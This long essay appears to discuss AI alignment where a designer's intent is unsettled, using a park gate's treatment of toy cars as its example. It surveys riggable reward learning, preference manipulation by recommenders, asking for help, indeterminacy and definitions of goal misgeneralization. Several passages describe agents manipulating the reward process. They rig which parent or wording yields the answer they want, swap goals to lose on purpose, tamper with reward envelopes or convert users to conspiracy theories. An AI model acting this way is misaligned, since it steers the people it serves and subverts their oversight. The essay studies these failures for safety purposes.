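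Suppose a robot is inferring whether a person wants to build an L or a T. A person who wants the L places a block on the left 80% of the time, and a person who wants the T does so 20% of the time. If the robot starts at 50% for each shape, one block on the left raises the probability of the L to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. A person who wants the T can correct this by placing later blocks elsewhere. But if the person hasn't chosen a shape, and put both blocks on the left only because the box was there, the robot still becomes 94% confident that they want the L. If it then finishes the L, the person may be pleased, and the experiment will count as a success.

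### What a question appears to be worth

A method of this kind can overestimate the value of a question, as in the park gate example. Suppose the gate gives equal probability to the motor, noise and weight rules. It loses 1 for each vehicle it treats wrongly and 0.1 for each question it asks the designer.

| Question | Rules still possible | Chance of error without asking | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
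| Silent electric car | motor, noise, weight | 1/3 | 1/3 − 0.1 ≈ 0.23 |
| Toy car, once the designer has refused the electric car | motor, weight | 1/2 | 1/2 − 0.1 = 0.4 |

Two of the three rules would refuse the electric car, so refusing it without asking the designer has a one in three chance of being wrong. Asking removes that risk and is worth the effort. The designer's answer eliminates the noise rule. The other two rules give different answers for the toy car, so any guess by the gate has a one in two chance of being wrong, and the second question appears even more valuable than the first.

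The second calculation counts an error that cannot occur, since the motor and weight rules are both admissible completions. If the question is meant to find out what the designer already wants, it prevents no error and adds a penalty of 0.1.

Someone could defend the calculation by treating the probabilities as a forecast of what the designer will say when asked. The figure of 0.4 then measures the benefit of matching a decision the designer is about to make. That benefit may well justify asking the designer to decide, but the gate's calculation doesn't reveal a wish the designer already had.

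Confusing the two can also make the gate less certain about cases the designer has already settled, such as silent electric cars. Suppose the gate asks about the toy car first. The motor rule refuses it and the other two admit it, so this question also appears to save 0.23. If the designer, who had no existing wish about the toy car, says "admit" on the spur of the moment, the gate discards the motor rule. That leaves the noise and weight rules, and the probability that the gate should admit silent electric cars rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

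### When the asker can choose the reply

As with the two phone calls, the designer may say yes to the toy car if the question mentions a four-year-old and no if it mentions small motors. Suppose the gate chooses the wording, scores 1 for following the rule it has learned, and loses 0.2 whenever it has to lower its barrier. If it asks about the four-year-old, it learns to admit the toy car and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it asks about motors, it learns to refuse and scores 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. A gate built to maximise its score will therefore ask about the four-year-old, which determines the designer's answer even though the question is honest and the reply is sincere.

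Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give exact definitions for this problem. They study an agent that learns its reward while also trying to earn it. A learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions given the agent's whole history of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if those probabilities come entirely from what the history reveals about the environment. In symbols, there must be a fixed assignment η, which gives each environment μ its own probabilities for reward functions, such that

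*P*(*R* | history) = Σ *P*(*R* | η, μ) *P*(μ | history)

where the sum covers all possible environments. The agent can then learn which environment it is in, but it can't change which reward goes with that environment. A weaker property is being unriggable, which means that the average of the reward functions the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it plans to do. If some plan changes that average, the process is riggable.

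Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1. The type of process depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's belief | Type of learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | unriggable but influenceable |
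| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. If their answers are independent, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent they ask, so choosing whom to ask can't shift the average. But when those answers differ, the career depends on whom the child asks, so no fixed assignment can give the right probabilities. In the riggable case, the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

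The silent electric car corresponds to the case where the parents agree, because every wording gets the same reply. The toy car corresponds to the case where the mother and father are sure to disagree, because the two wordings are sure to get different replies. The process is riggable even if the reply depends less strongly on the wording, since the gate can still shift the average.

Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent whose learning process was riggable on a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. They compared it with an agent for which the mother's answer was correct by definition. When the mother was certain to say banker and the father doctor, the riggable agent first went to the mother to get the answer "banker", then collected the money, and earned 9.5. The other agent went straight to the money and earned 9.9. When both parents were certain to say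 doctor, the riggable agent avoided them. Without an answer, it gave equal weight to both careers, so it took the money and valued the result at 4.9, though the correct reward was −0.1.

Making the process unriggable isn't always enough. A chess program could get its goal from a coin toss. Heads means it plays white and should make white win, and tails means the same for black. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals without swapping the sides. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

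The 2020 paper's remedy is to make the goal depend on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that person would have written had the agent stayed switched off, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. This can prevent manipulation, but the designer of the gate may be as undecided with the gate off as with it on, and then there may be no fact about what the designer would have written about toys.

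### When a system changes what people want

In the example of the child, the parents' views stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that can change what people want. They describe a recommender system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first recommendation and rates it −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one +100. His ratings add up to zero after two recommendations and +100 after three. A system that maximizes this total and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

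Bob at first wants the system never to show him such material, and later wants it always to do so. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under all the preferences a person could come to have. They compared eight possible objectives and found problems with each. Using Bob's final preferences leaves the system free to shape them. Using his initial preferences can prevent them from changing, so the system could keep him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one.

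Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective allows only policies that are at least as good as inaction under each of the person's possible preferences. In Bob's case, this leaves only inaction. Avoiding all influence isn't a solution either, since changing people may be the main purpose of a teaching or therapy system. They conclude that someone has to make a normative choice about which preferences count.

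Bob has a definite preference at each moment, so his problem is too many answers, whereas the gate's designer has no preference about toy cars until someone asks. Carroll and colleagues' mathematics gives every state of mind a complete reward function, which leaves no obvious way to represent the designer before the question. Giving both outputs a value of zero would wrongly represent the designer as indifferent. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the designer's situation. It argues that people construct preferences through interaction, so an AI system helps to produce the signals it is supposed to optimise. If alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, a system that gets people's agreement by shaping what they want counts as aligned, just like one that respects their preferences.

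### What learning without influence requires

The definition of an uninfluenceable process has a further consequence for the toy car, although this is an inference and not a result that Armstrong and colleagues state.

Such a process needs an assignment that gives each environment its probabilities for the intended function, whatever the learner does. If a fact about the designer settles the answer and the learner can't change that fact, the assignment can use it and the learner can discover it. The designer's wish is such a fact for the silent electric car, but there is no such fact for the toy car. The assignment could instead use the reply to a fixed questionnaire, a town council vote, a coin toss, or a standing default of "refuse", but only if someone lays down a rule that this counts as the answer. Learning free of influence therefore needs either a fact about the designer that is fixed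 in advance or a stipulated rule.

"In advance" here means independently of the learner's actions. The council could vote next month, as long as the gate can't influence the vote. The grid experiment also relied on a stipulated rule, because the mother and father disagreed and the mother's answer was correct only because the researchers had chosen a default policy of walking to her.

An uninfluenceable rule can still be a bad one, such as "Admit everything", which would let in buses. The designer also has to stipulate a rule before the learner can exploit the lack of one, which is a drawback if they would rather decide about toy cars when one arrives. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The designer could still postpone the decision by not letting the gate choose which question to ask. For example,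 the gate could follow a fixed script that mentions both the four-year-old and the motor, but someone would have to write the script before the first toy car arrived.

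## Methods for acting when there is no answer to find

The gate must do something when a toy car arrives, even if no further evidence could reveal what the designer wanted. It can stop and ask, follow a rule for open cases, leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it, or apply a value function that people have built for such cases. These methods all work without an existing answer, but each requires someone to make a choice, either when the toy car arrives or during the system's design.

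### Noticing a new case and asking

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered worktops. If there is later a vase on the worktop, the training data don't show whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut argues that developers can't train a robot for every situation, because the world keeps changing, and that people can't watch every robot all the time. He proposes that the robot should recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing.

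Recognising the situation is hard. Plaut and his colleagues tested this in *CoinRun*, the game in which the coin had always been at the right-hand end during training. At each step the agent could carry on or ask a mentor to take over for the rest of the level. Some established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked when it gave no action a high probability, and in the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. Thefixed-probability method works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer, so it eventually asks. This method would be much less useful if running to the wall did harm. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

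Even a perfect novelty detector would treat the silent electric car and the toy car alike, because both are new. It would also miss a familiar vehicle that the designer has never made up their mind about.

A model's confidence has a similar limit. Plaut's group gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and looked at the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. In models fine-tuned for chat, these probabilities didn't match how often the model was right, but answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be right. Every question had one correct answer, so this result doesn't apply to the toy car, where there is no correct answer to predict.

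In another experiment, the group told language models that they could quit a task. Twelve models attempted 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsers, and another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. The researchers hadn't yet tried a prompt that asked for safe behavior without offering the option to quit, so we don't know how much of the gain came from quitting. One listed reason to quit was needing more information about what the model should be doing. A designer who is undecided can't provide that information, but quitting still leaves the decision to the designer.

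### What a request for help can guarantee

Asking for help has some theoretical support. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to none. It can't learn which is which by trial, because a wrong choice is permanent. Plaut and his co-authors therefore let the agent ask a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. They prove that some algorithm performs nearly as well as the mentor over time while asking less and less often. If the number of questions equaled the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 10 times in its first 100 steps but only 1,000 times in its first million.

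The proof assumes that the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. That is reasonable when the mentor's answers follow a settled view. But if an undecided mentor admits a toy car on a whim, the agent learns little about whether the mentor will admit a toy tractor.

A second theorem covers agents that can't ask anyone for help. In each situation, the agent either follows what it learned in training or falls back on a policy that people know is safe, which always earns a reward of zero. At first it follows its training only in situations close to the training data, and it extends this to less familiar situations only as far as it can tolerate the possible mistakes. The theorem requires that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar.

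The park gate has no such fallback. It can't abstain by keeping the barrier down, because that refuses the toy car, and refusal is one of the two outputs in dispute. Someone has to either decide beforehand that wrongly excluding a child matters less than wrongly admitting a toy, or give the gate a third output, such as ringing the park office.

If the gate does ask, the designer's reply is a new decision, and the gate should record it as one. As the earlier calculation showed, a gate that mistakes an "admit" decided on the spot for an existing wish drops the motor rule and becomes less certain about silent electric cars. If it instead records the reply as a new decision about toys, it can keep the motor rule with an exception for toys, and its certainty about silent electric cars doesn't change.

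A useful record would contain the exact question, the date, who answered, and which cases the answer was meant to cover. It could also include whether the person remembers holding the view before, though people's memory of this is unreliable. A later developer could then reopen the decision without wondering whether they were overruling a long-held wish.

Plaut expects that asking a supervisor will stop working if there are too many agents for each supervisor. For high-stakes uses, he says we shouldn't deploy agents that we can't at least partly supervise, but he admits that commercial pressure may lead people to deploy them anyway. He also defends the method by saying that an agent uncertain of its true objective has an incentive to ask about it. This argument holds for the vase, whose owner almost certainly wants it intact, but it assumes that a true objective exists.

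Wei Dai feared that a system that is careful in unfamiliar situations will be paralysed or settle for poor choices. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 1 under every admissible completion, while an unfamiliar plan is worth 100 under nine completions and −1 under a tenth. A system that compares worst cases takes the familiar plan, giving up a possible 100 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Plaut proposes letting a supervisor decide when a risk is worth taking, which is a good solution if the supervisor understands the situation. But Dai suspected that people's own values make sense only in a small range of situations, and outside that range a supervisor's reply might be as arbitrary as the system's guess.

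### Acting on what all the completions share

A gate can handle many unfamiliar cases without asking a question. If every admissible completion refuses the silent electric car, and the gate has access to those completions, it can refuse the car too. It needs a rule only for cases where the completions differ.

The philosopher Robert Williams has worked out such a rule for decisions that depend on an indeterminate fact. In his main example, a man called Alpha is about to enter a machine that will scramble his mind and body. A person called Omega will come out, and there will be no fact about whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that costs him about $100 now and pays Omega thousands. Alpha cares only about himself. On the figures in Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, the values are:

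| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | +100 | −100 |
| **Refuse and have a party** | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha an even chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. In the actual case there are no probabilities to average. Williams calls each acceptable way of settling whether Alpha survives a sharpening, which plays the same role as an admissible completion. One sharpening favours investing and the other refusing.

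Williams considers two rules. Under Caprice, an option is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening. Under Randomize, the person chooses at random, giving each option a probability equal to the share of sharpenings that recommend it. He prefers Randomize for Alpha because always refusing would treat Omega as a stranger, always investing would treat Omega as Alpha, and either policy would assume an answer to a question that has none.

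Caprice is easy to apply to the toy car. The motor rule excludes it and the weight rule admits it, so either output is permissible. Randomize is harder because the chances depend on how we count the completions. With one motor rule and one weight rule, the gate admits half of all toy cars. Suppose we replace the weight rule with three versions, set at 100, 110 and 120 kg, that all fit what the designer wants. Three of the four rules now admit the toy, so the chance rises to three quarters even though nothing about the designer has changed. Williams allows for a measure of how much each sharpening counts, but an undecided designer is unlikely to have supplied one.

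He also distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to toss a coin. Someone who picks one of two equally good cupcakes for no reason has chosen a cupcake, but tossing a coin to decide is a third option that needs its own justification. This distinction is hard to maintain for a machine, because an engineer who puts a random number generator in the gate has chosen to randomise, which the designer may never have approved.

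### Why one choice should limit the next

A gate that chose at random for each vehicle, with even chances, would treat a toy car and a toy tractor differently half the time, although the designer wants them treated alike. Williams's theory, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, rules this out because earlier choices constrain later ones. On this theory, a series of choices is unacceptable if no single sharpening permits the whole series. So once the gate has admitted a toy car, it must also admit a toy tractor.

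There are two ways to understand this constraint. Alpha may remain uncertain and keep track of his choices so that they don't conflict, or he may make up his mind, so that after investing he judges that Omega will be him. Williams's later paper follows the second account, which he calls mind-making. The first is better for a gate, because a log of past admissions would keep its decisions consistent, while mind-making would lead it to report falsely that its designer wants toy cars admitted.

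Sarah Moss denies that earlier choices in themselves bind later ones. Her paper *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* defends the view that no rule of rationality essentially concerns how a person's states at different times fit together. It also objects to Williams's theory and offers alternatives. Part of this dispute doesn't affect the gate, because its designer wants toy cars and toy tractors treated alike now, and that present wish justifies checking the log. Without such a wish, consistency would need another justification, such as fairness to the second child. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* surveys several approaches to moral decisions of this kind and concludes that we can't yet say which is right.

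### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks many difficult decisions are not cases of indeterminacy. In *Human in the Loop!*, she calls two options "on a par" if we can compare them but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, as with a career in medicine and one in architecture. She says the relation between the options never permits an arbitrary choice when they are on a par, though it always does when the difficulty comes from uncertainty, from options that can't be compared, or from indeterminacy.

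A standard test separates such cases from ties. If two options are equal, a small improvement to one should make it the better choice. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the example of Sartre's student, who must choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. If he could do slightly more for the Free French than he first thought, he would still be torn, so the options weren't equal.

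Suppose the park's designer is torn in the same way, and a manufacturer then offers a slightly quieter toy motor. If the designer is still torn, admitting and refusing the toy weren't tied. But the test can't show that they are on a par, because indeterminate weights give the same result. In a calculation adapted from one of Williams's examples, admitting the toy scores 20 for children's pleasure and refusing it scores 25 for quiet. Pleasure's share of the total weight is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and no fact fixes it more exactly. The quieter motor adds 1 to the total for admitting, but which option has the higher total still depends on pleasure's exact share.

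| Weight on pleasure | Refuse | Admit | Admit with quieter motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 12 | 13 |

The designer should refuse at one end of the range and admit at the other, with or without the improvement. Williams concludes that conflicts between values are a special case of indeterminacy and don't require a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Chang and Williams also disagree about coin tosses, though less than it first appears. In Chang's example of indeterminacy, Jack must sort a borderline bald man into the "bald" or "not bald" pile. Tossing a coin seems fine there, but nothing important depends on the result. Williams imagines that Alpha will receive some luxuries and must choose who does the forced labour that provides them, either Omega or a third person whose work would be much lighter. Omega should do it if Omega is Alpha, and otherwise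 the third person should. Tossing a coin seems callous in this case, even though the difficulty comes entirely from its being indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. The stakes may therefore explain much of what Chang attributes to parity.

According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang holds that people faced with options on a par either commit or drift. Someone who commits to a life with Harry thereby makes him the best partner for them, which he wasn't before. Someone who drifts into a relationship with Harry still chooses him intentionally, but he remains on a par with Tom and Dick.

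The designer could likewise commit to the park as a place for children to play. That commitment would be a reason for the gate to admit toy tractors, and perhaps to reconsider scooters. If the designer lets the toy car in just because a child is crying, the decision covers only that toy car. The designer's reply could sound the same in both cases, so the designer would have to say which was meant. A prediction that the designer would commit couldn't replace the commitment, because on Chang's view the act of committing adds the value.

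Parity is also a claim about how good the options are, while the intended function depends on what the designer wants. The designer might be undecided even though the reasons clearly favour letting toy cars in, or might have committed to one option years ago even though the options are on a par. Chang's framework therefore explains how a designer can form an intention without discovering one, but we can't use it to tell whether the designer already has one.

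### Whether a machine can recognise such a choice

Chang wants machines to identify options on a par and pass the choice to a person. She is developing this idea as the Parity Model, with a UK research grant described in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*. An earlier paper, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019), applied her theory to the design, training and deployment of AI systems, but treated the difficulty of such choices as a kind of vagueness, a view she rejects.

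Wang doubts that current AI agents can identify hard choices, because their designers build them to optimise. One common method weights each objective and adds up the results. The planner of a self-driving car, for example, combines safety, comfort and progress into a single score and takes the path with the best score. With any two options, then, either one scores better or they tie. Even if a designer were torn over the toy car, a gate built this way would admit or refuse it by some margin that depended on weights an engineer picked.

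The other method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if some alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It would keep both outputs for the toy car, but it keeps far too many options in general. Wang points out that, in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, it would keep both, because the cake is better on one objective. The method also can't distinguish being indifferent between two options from being torn between them.

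Wang adds that asking a person is often too slow, and that a car's planner has to select a path at every time step. Wang explores using an ensemble of systems instead of a single optimiser. For the gate, an ensemble could contain one system for each admissible completion and flag the toy car when the systems disagree, provided that someone already knew which completions were admissible. Wang argues that even then, a machine could only pick an option arbitrarily. To resolve the choice as a person does, it would need the autonomy to change its own objectives, and whether to give it that autonomy is a difficult moral question.

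### Settling beforehand who decides

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every circumstance, usually because it would cost too much to foresee the circumstances, write them down or prove in court that they had occurred. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function to such a contract.

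Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why human workers cope better than robots with gaps in their instructions. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase in the way, even if the contract mentions only boxes, because they know that law and custom supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI systems that can connect their instructions to these outside norms, as people do.

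If the town has a custom about toys in parks, that custom can fill the gap even though the designer never thought about the question, but only because someone decided that the gate should follow local custom. If there is no custom, the parties can still agree on who decides. Economists have studied contracts that give one party control over whatever the contract leaves out, much as legislatures leave details to a regulator. That party may use the power for its own ends. For example, park office staff who dislike children could turn away every toy car without violating anything the designer had settled.

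AI companies now write long documents that serve some of the same purposes for language models. Anthropic acknowledges that the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models leaves many questions open. Where the text needs interpretation, the model should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, judged by the text, Anthropic's explanations and views about particular cases, and the model's understanding of Anthropic's broader intentions.

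This rule of interpretation resembles Dworkin's advice to judges, and like his method it can't choose between two readings that fit equally well. When one reading is more coherent, the rule gives the model an answer that Anthropic has, in a sense, agreed to be bound by, even though nobody at the company had thought of it.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a ranking of authority. OpenAI's own rules outrank a developer's instructions, which outrank a user's. Within that order, the model should follow the most plausible reading of what someone meant and ask for clarification when it can't work out the best course. The document also sets defaults for when nobody has given an instruction, which developers or users can often change. For an undecided user, the ranking and the defaults are more useful than a search for the most plausible meaning, because they establish whose decision counts and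 what the model should do until that person decides.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by He and colleagues, points out that legal systems control ambiguity through appeals and rules of interpretation, while AI training has little comparable. The researchers tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules, and the other was to instruct the models applying the rules on how to interpret them. Both made a panel of interpreters more consistent.

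Greater consistency helps people predict what a model will do, but it isn't evidence that the interpreters have found what the rule's author meant. If the author had no view, whoever approves a new wording that everyone reads the same way is making a new decision.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues looked for scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflict. They gave these to twelve leading models and found more than 70,000 in which the models' behavior diverged significantly. Divergence was a good predictor of problems in the specifications, including contradictory and ambiguous principles. This gives a company a practical way to find gaps before users do. Divergence alone doesn't show which gaps are unsettled, so the company would have to look at each case and say whether it was clarifying the document or adding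 to it.

### Building a value function openly

A document leaves much to the judgment of whoever interprets it. In 2019, Armstrong proposed a more complete solution, which was to use a person's incomplete and conflicting preferences to construct a utility function covering every situation. He said that people would be building this function, and that it would be dangerous to assume it already existed and could be discovered.

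The raw material is what Armstrong calls partial preferences. A partial preference exists in someone's mental picture of the world and compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. The construction has roughly four steps:

1. Collect partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind, and note how strong each preference is.
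2. Group similar preferences and extend them to new situations, giving less weight to those about extreme situations.
3. Put the preferences on a common scale and add them up, so that compromises emerge from the total.
4. Adjust the weights to reflect the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

The second step can help with concepts that stop making sense in new situations. Someone who likes "natural" products may mostly care that they are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to apply to an unfamiliar future than "natural" is.

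In the toy car example, the outcome depends heavily on the details. The two phone calls described earlier, one about a four-year-old and one about small motors, are both short hypothetical questions, but they produce opposite preferences, and Armstrong's method would keep both. Suppose quiet gets a weight of 3 and children's play a weight of 2, so the gate keeps the toy out. The designer also wishes to be less irritable about children, but has never considered how much a wish of this kind should count. If it doubles the weight on play to 4, the gate admits the toy. If it raises the weight by only a quarter, to 2.5, the gate still keeps the toy out.

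So the rules of construction need a justification that doesn't appeal to a hidden answer. Armstrong offers several. He wants a utility function because he expects it to remain stable if an AI system modifies itself, whereas looser preferences might drift. He starts from partial preferences because of what he calls a normative assumption, which no fact about the world requires. He also lets people's views about the method influence it. But the standard procedure must first combine those views, including any that reject it, so this can't justify the procedure to someone who objects to it.

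His best argument is that many of the details may not matter. A strong preference against killing everyone should survive any sensible way of combining preferences, so even a rough version of the function would rule out most disasters. This is plausible where a person's preferences are strong and mostly agree with each other. Developers could test it by varying the weights and the grouping method to see which outputs change. The gate would keep out buses under every reasonable variation, but the decision about the toy car would change. In cases like the toy car, choosing the construction rule determines the outcome, so someone has to take responsibility for that choice.

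One critic of Armstrong's plan valued the existence of positive conscious experiences but couldn't see how machine learning would extend that preference to an arbitrary physical system, since nobody knows which systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do this yet. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that alignment shouldn't treat human preferences as basic. Another problem is that Armstrong's function would correct a person's false beliefs but preserve faults such as selfishness.

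People might also reject the result. Armstrong expected that if an AI system told someone "this is what you really prefer", they would almost inevitably say no. He suggested that involving the person in building the function might make them more willing to accept it. He also suggested that, if we were confident the function was safe, we might want the system to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. One reader replied that anyone who discovered this would trust the system less and resist it more. Such manipulation is also hard to reconcile with the plan's main advantage, which is that the plan openly treats the function as something people have made and can therefore argue about.

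## What counts as aligned behavior where intent is unsettled

Suppose the gate admits the toy car before anyone has decided whether it should admit toys. Under most definitions of alignment, we can't say whether this was aligned behavior, because those definitions compare what a system does with what its designer wants, and here the designer doesn't want anything definite.

### An objective with no value for the new case

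The standard definition of goal misgeneralization comes from Langosco and colleagues. They train an agent to maximise a reward *R*, which they call the intended objective, and then change its environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it appears to be capably optimising a different reward, *R*′. To rule out plain incompetence, they also require that the agent's path be more probable for something pursuing a reward than for a "device", their word for a policy that nobody has optimised.

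Later definitions keep this comparison. *Goal Misgeneralization* extends it beyond reinforcement learning and adds that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, at least after slight tuning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires the agent's policies on new distributions to be very suboptimal under the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that goal misgeneralization can occur if training maximises average reward but not if it minimises the worst expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible result. Calculating regret requires a reward for the situation in question.

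All these definitions therefore need a score for the new case. *CoinRun* has one, because its designers wanted the agent to reach the coin wherever it was. At the park, the designer has not assigned a value to admitting a toy car. Without that value, the gate's reward is neither low nor high, and none of the definitions settles the case.

A reward program will usually return a number even where the designer's intent is unsettled. Suppose the gate's program subtracts 1 whenever a motor passes the barrier. Admitting the toy car then scores −1, and by the formal definition the gate may have misgeneralized. But the designer wrote that line of code with cars in mind and had no intention about toys, so its output for a toy is not an "intended objective".

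A member of Langosco's team later acknowledged this weakness in an online discussion, writing that extending a reward function beyond the training distribution is doubtful, but that every other definition they knew of had similarly serious flaws. Another participant observed that most training objectives make sense only for the data they were written for. For example, "Predict the next word of this human-written text" has no right answer where no human has written anything.

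This complaint doesn't hold in general, since the reward for the coin still applies to levels with the coin in a new place. Extending a reward to new inputs is justified when the designer's intent also covers them. In the same discussion, one reader disliked the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests that some natural, correct generalization exists. Another replied that programmers often say their software did the wrong thing, meaning that it departed from the plan in their heads. That reply works for the coin but not for the toy car, because the designer's plan doesn't include toys.

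*Bounded Alignment* (2025) raises the same worry, that the word "alignment" implies there is something to align with when nobody can rigorously define a unique set of human values or preferences. That may be true of humanity's values as a whole, but it doesn't follow that a gate can't be aligned or misaligned with one designer about buses.

### Three verdicts

We can repair the definition by comparing behavior with every admissible completion instead of a single objective. There are then three possible verdicts on an output *y* for an input *x*:

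- *y* is intended on every completion if *A*(*x*) contains only *y*.
- *y* is unintended on every completion if *A*(*x*) doesn't contain *y*.
- *y* is neither if *A*(*x*) contains *y* and at least one other output.

When behavior covers several inputs, we ask whether all, none or only some of the completions match it on every input. Suppose again that the gate can also fine an owner, that the designer doesn't want to fine families over toys, and that the designer wants toy cars and toy tractors treated alike.

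| What the gate does | If the designer's rule admitted toys | If the designer's rule refused toys | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a bus | fits | fits | intended on every completion |
| Fines a toy car's owner | conflicts | conflicts | unintended on every completion |
| Admits a toy car | fits | conflicts | neither |
| Admits toy cars but refuses toy tractors | conflicts | conflicts | unintended on every completion |

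The toy car is an unsettled case, but the gate can still handle it wrongly by issuing a fine or treating toys inconsistently.

The same approach works for rewards. In the maze experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, if the designer had no view on whether colour or shape should matter, one completion rewards yellow things and another rewards lines. The agent that chose the gem does well under the first and badly under the second, so we classify its behaviour as "neither". An agent that ran straight to an empty corner would do badly under both, and we could call that goal misgeneralization without deciding between colour and shape.

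There must be at least one admissible completion, because otherwise any statement about "every completion" is trivially true. "Neither" also shouldn't cover cases where the designer is indifferent, because an indifferent designer has approved both outputs.

A company could abuse the third verdict by declaring any embarrassing output unsettled. Anyone who claims that verdict should therefore have to produce two complete rules that fit everything known about the designer, including memos and stated reasons, but lead to different answers in that case. The motor and weight rules meet this test for the toy car, but no such pair exists for the silent electric car.

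### Trying to do what someone wants

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of definition, under which an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. If an assistant buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, the assistant has failed judged by the outcome. Christiano still counts it as aligned, because it was trying to buy what the operator wanted and was wrong only about which fruit that was. Under his definition, knowing more about the operator would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

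A system can meet this definition even when there is nothing that the operator wants, because it is possible to look for something that doesn't exist, as when someone searches a drawer for a letter that nobody wrote. A system that believes the designer has a view about toys can try to act on that view even if the designer has none. It would count as aligned by motive whichever way it treated the toy car, and its mistake would be believing that the designer had a view.

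Once a system knows that the designer is undecided about toys, it can no longer sensibly try to match the designer's wish about them. It can still try to satisfy settled wishes, such as the wish to hear about new kinds of vehicle or to have similar toys treated alike. Christiano's account includes some of this, since his aligned system also tries to do what the operator wants when deciding whether to ask a question, weighing how important the decision is and how annoying the question would be.

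Where intent is unsettled, alignment under the definition by motive depends on how a system reached its output. For example, two sophisticated gates might both admit the toy car. One searches the designer's records, finds nothing, applies an agreed default and reports the case. The other earns points for every admission and words its question to get a yes. The output is neither aligned nor misaligned in both cases, but only the gate that reported the case was trying to do what the designer wanted.

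Christiano defines an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. He calls this definition extremely imprecise and thinks "what the operator wants" is even more problematic than "trying". He also warns against equating a system's motive with the objective its developers trained it on, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness without making that their aim. A simple gate probably has no motives at all. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* avoids the question of motive by requiring only that the behavior look like good performance of some task, whether or not the system represents a goal.

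Wei Dai objected that Christiano's definition treats helping people understand their own values as part of "competence" rather than "alignment", which suggests that this work is less important. His objection is stronger where intent is unsettled, because helping the designer form a view about toys may then be most of what a good system can do. Under Christiano's definition, a system that sincerely tries to do this but does it badly would still count as aligned.

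### Labels on novel test cases

Whichever definition developers prefer, they usually test a system by collecting new cases and asking someone to label them. Labeling the toy car requires a new decision, so the developer judges the gate by a standard that didn't exist during training.

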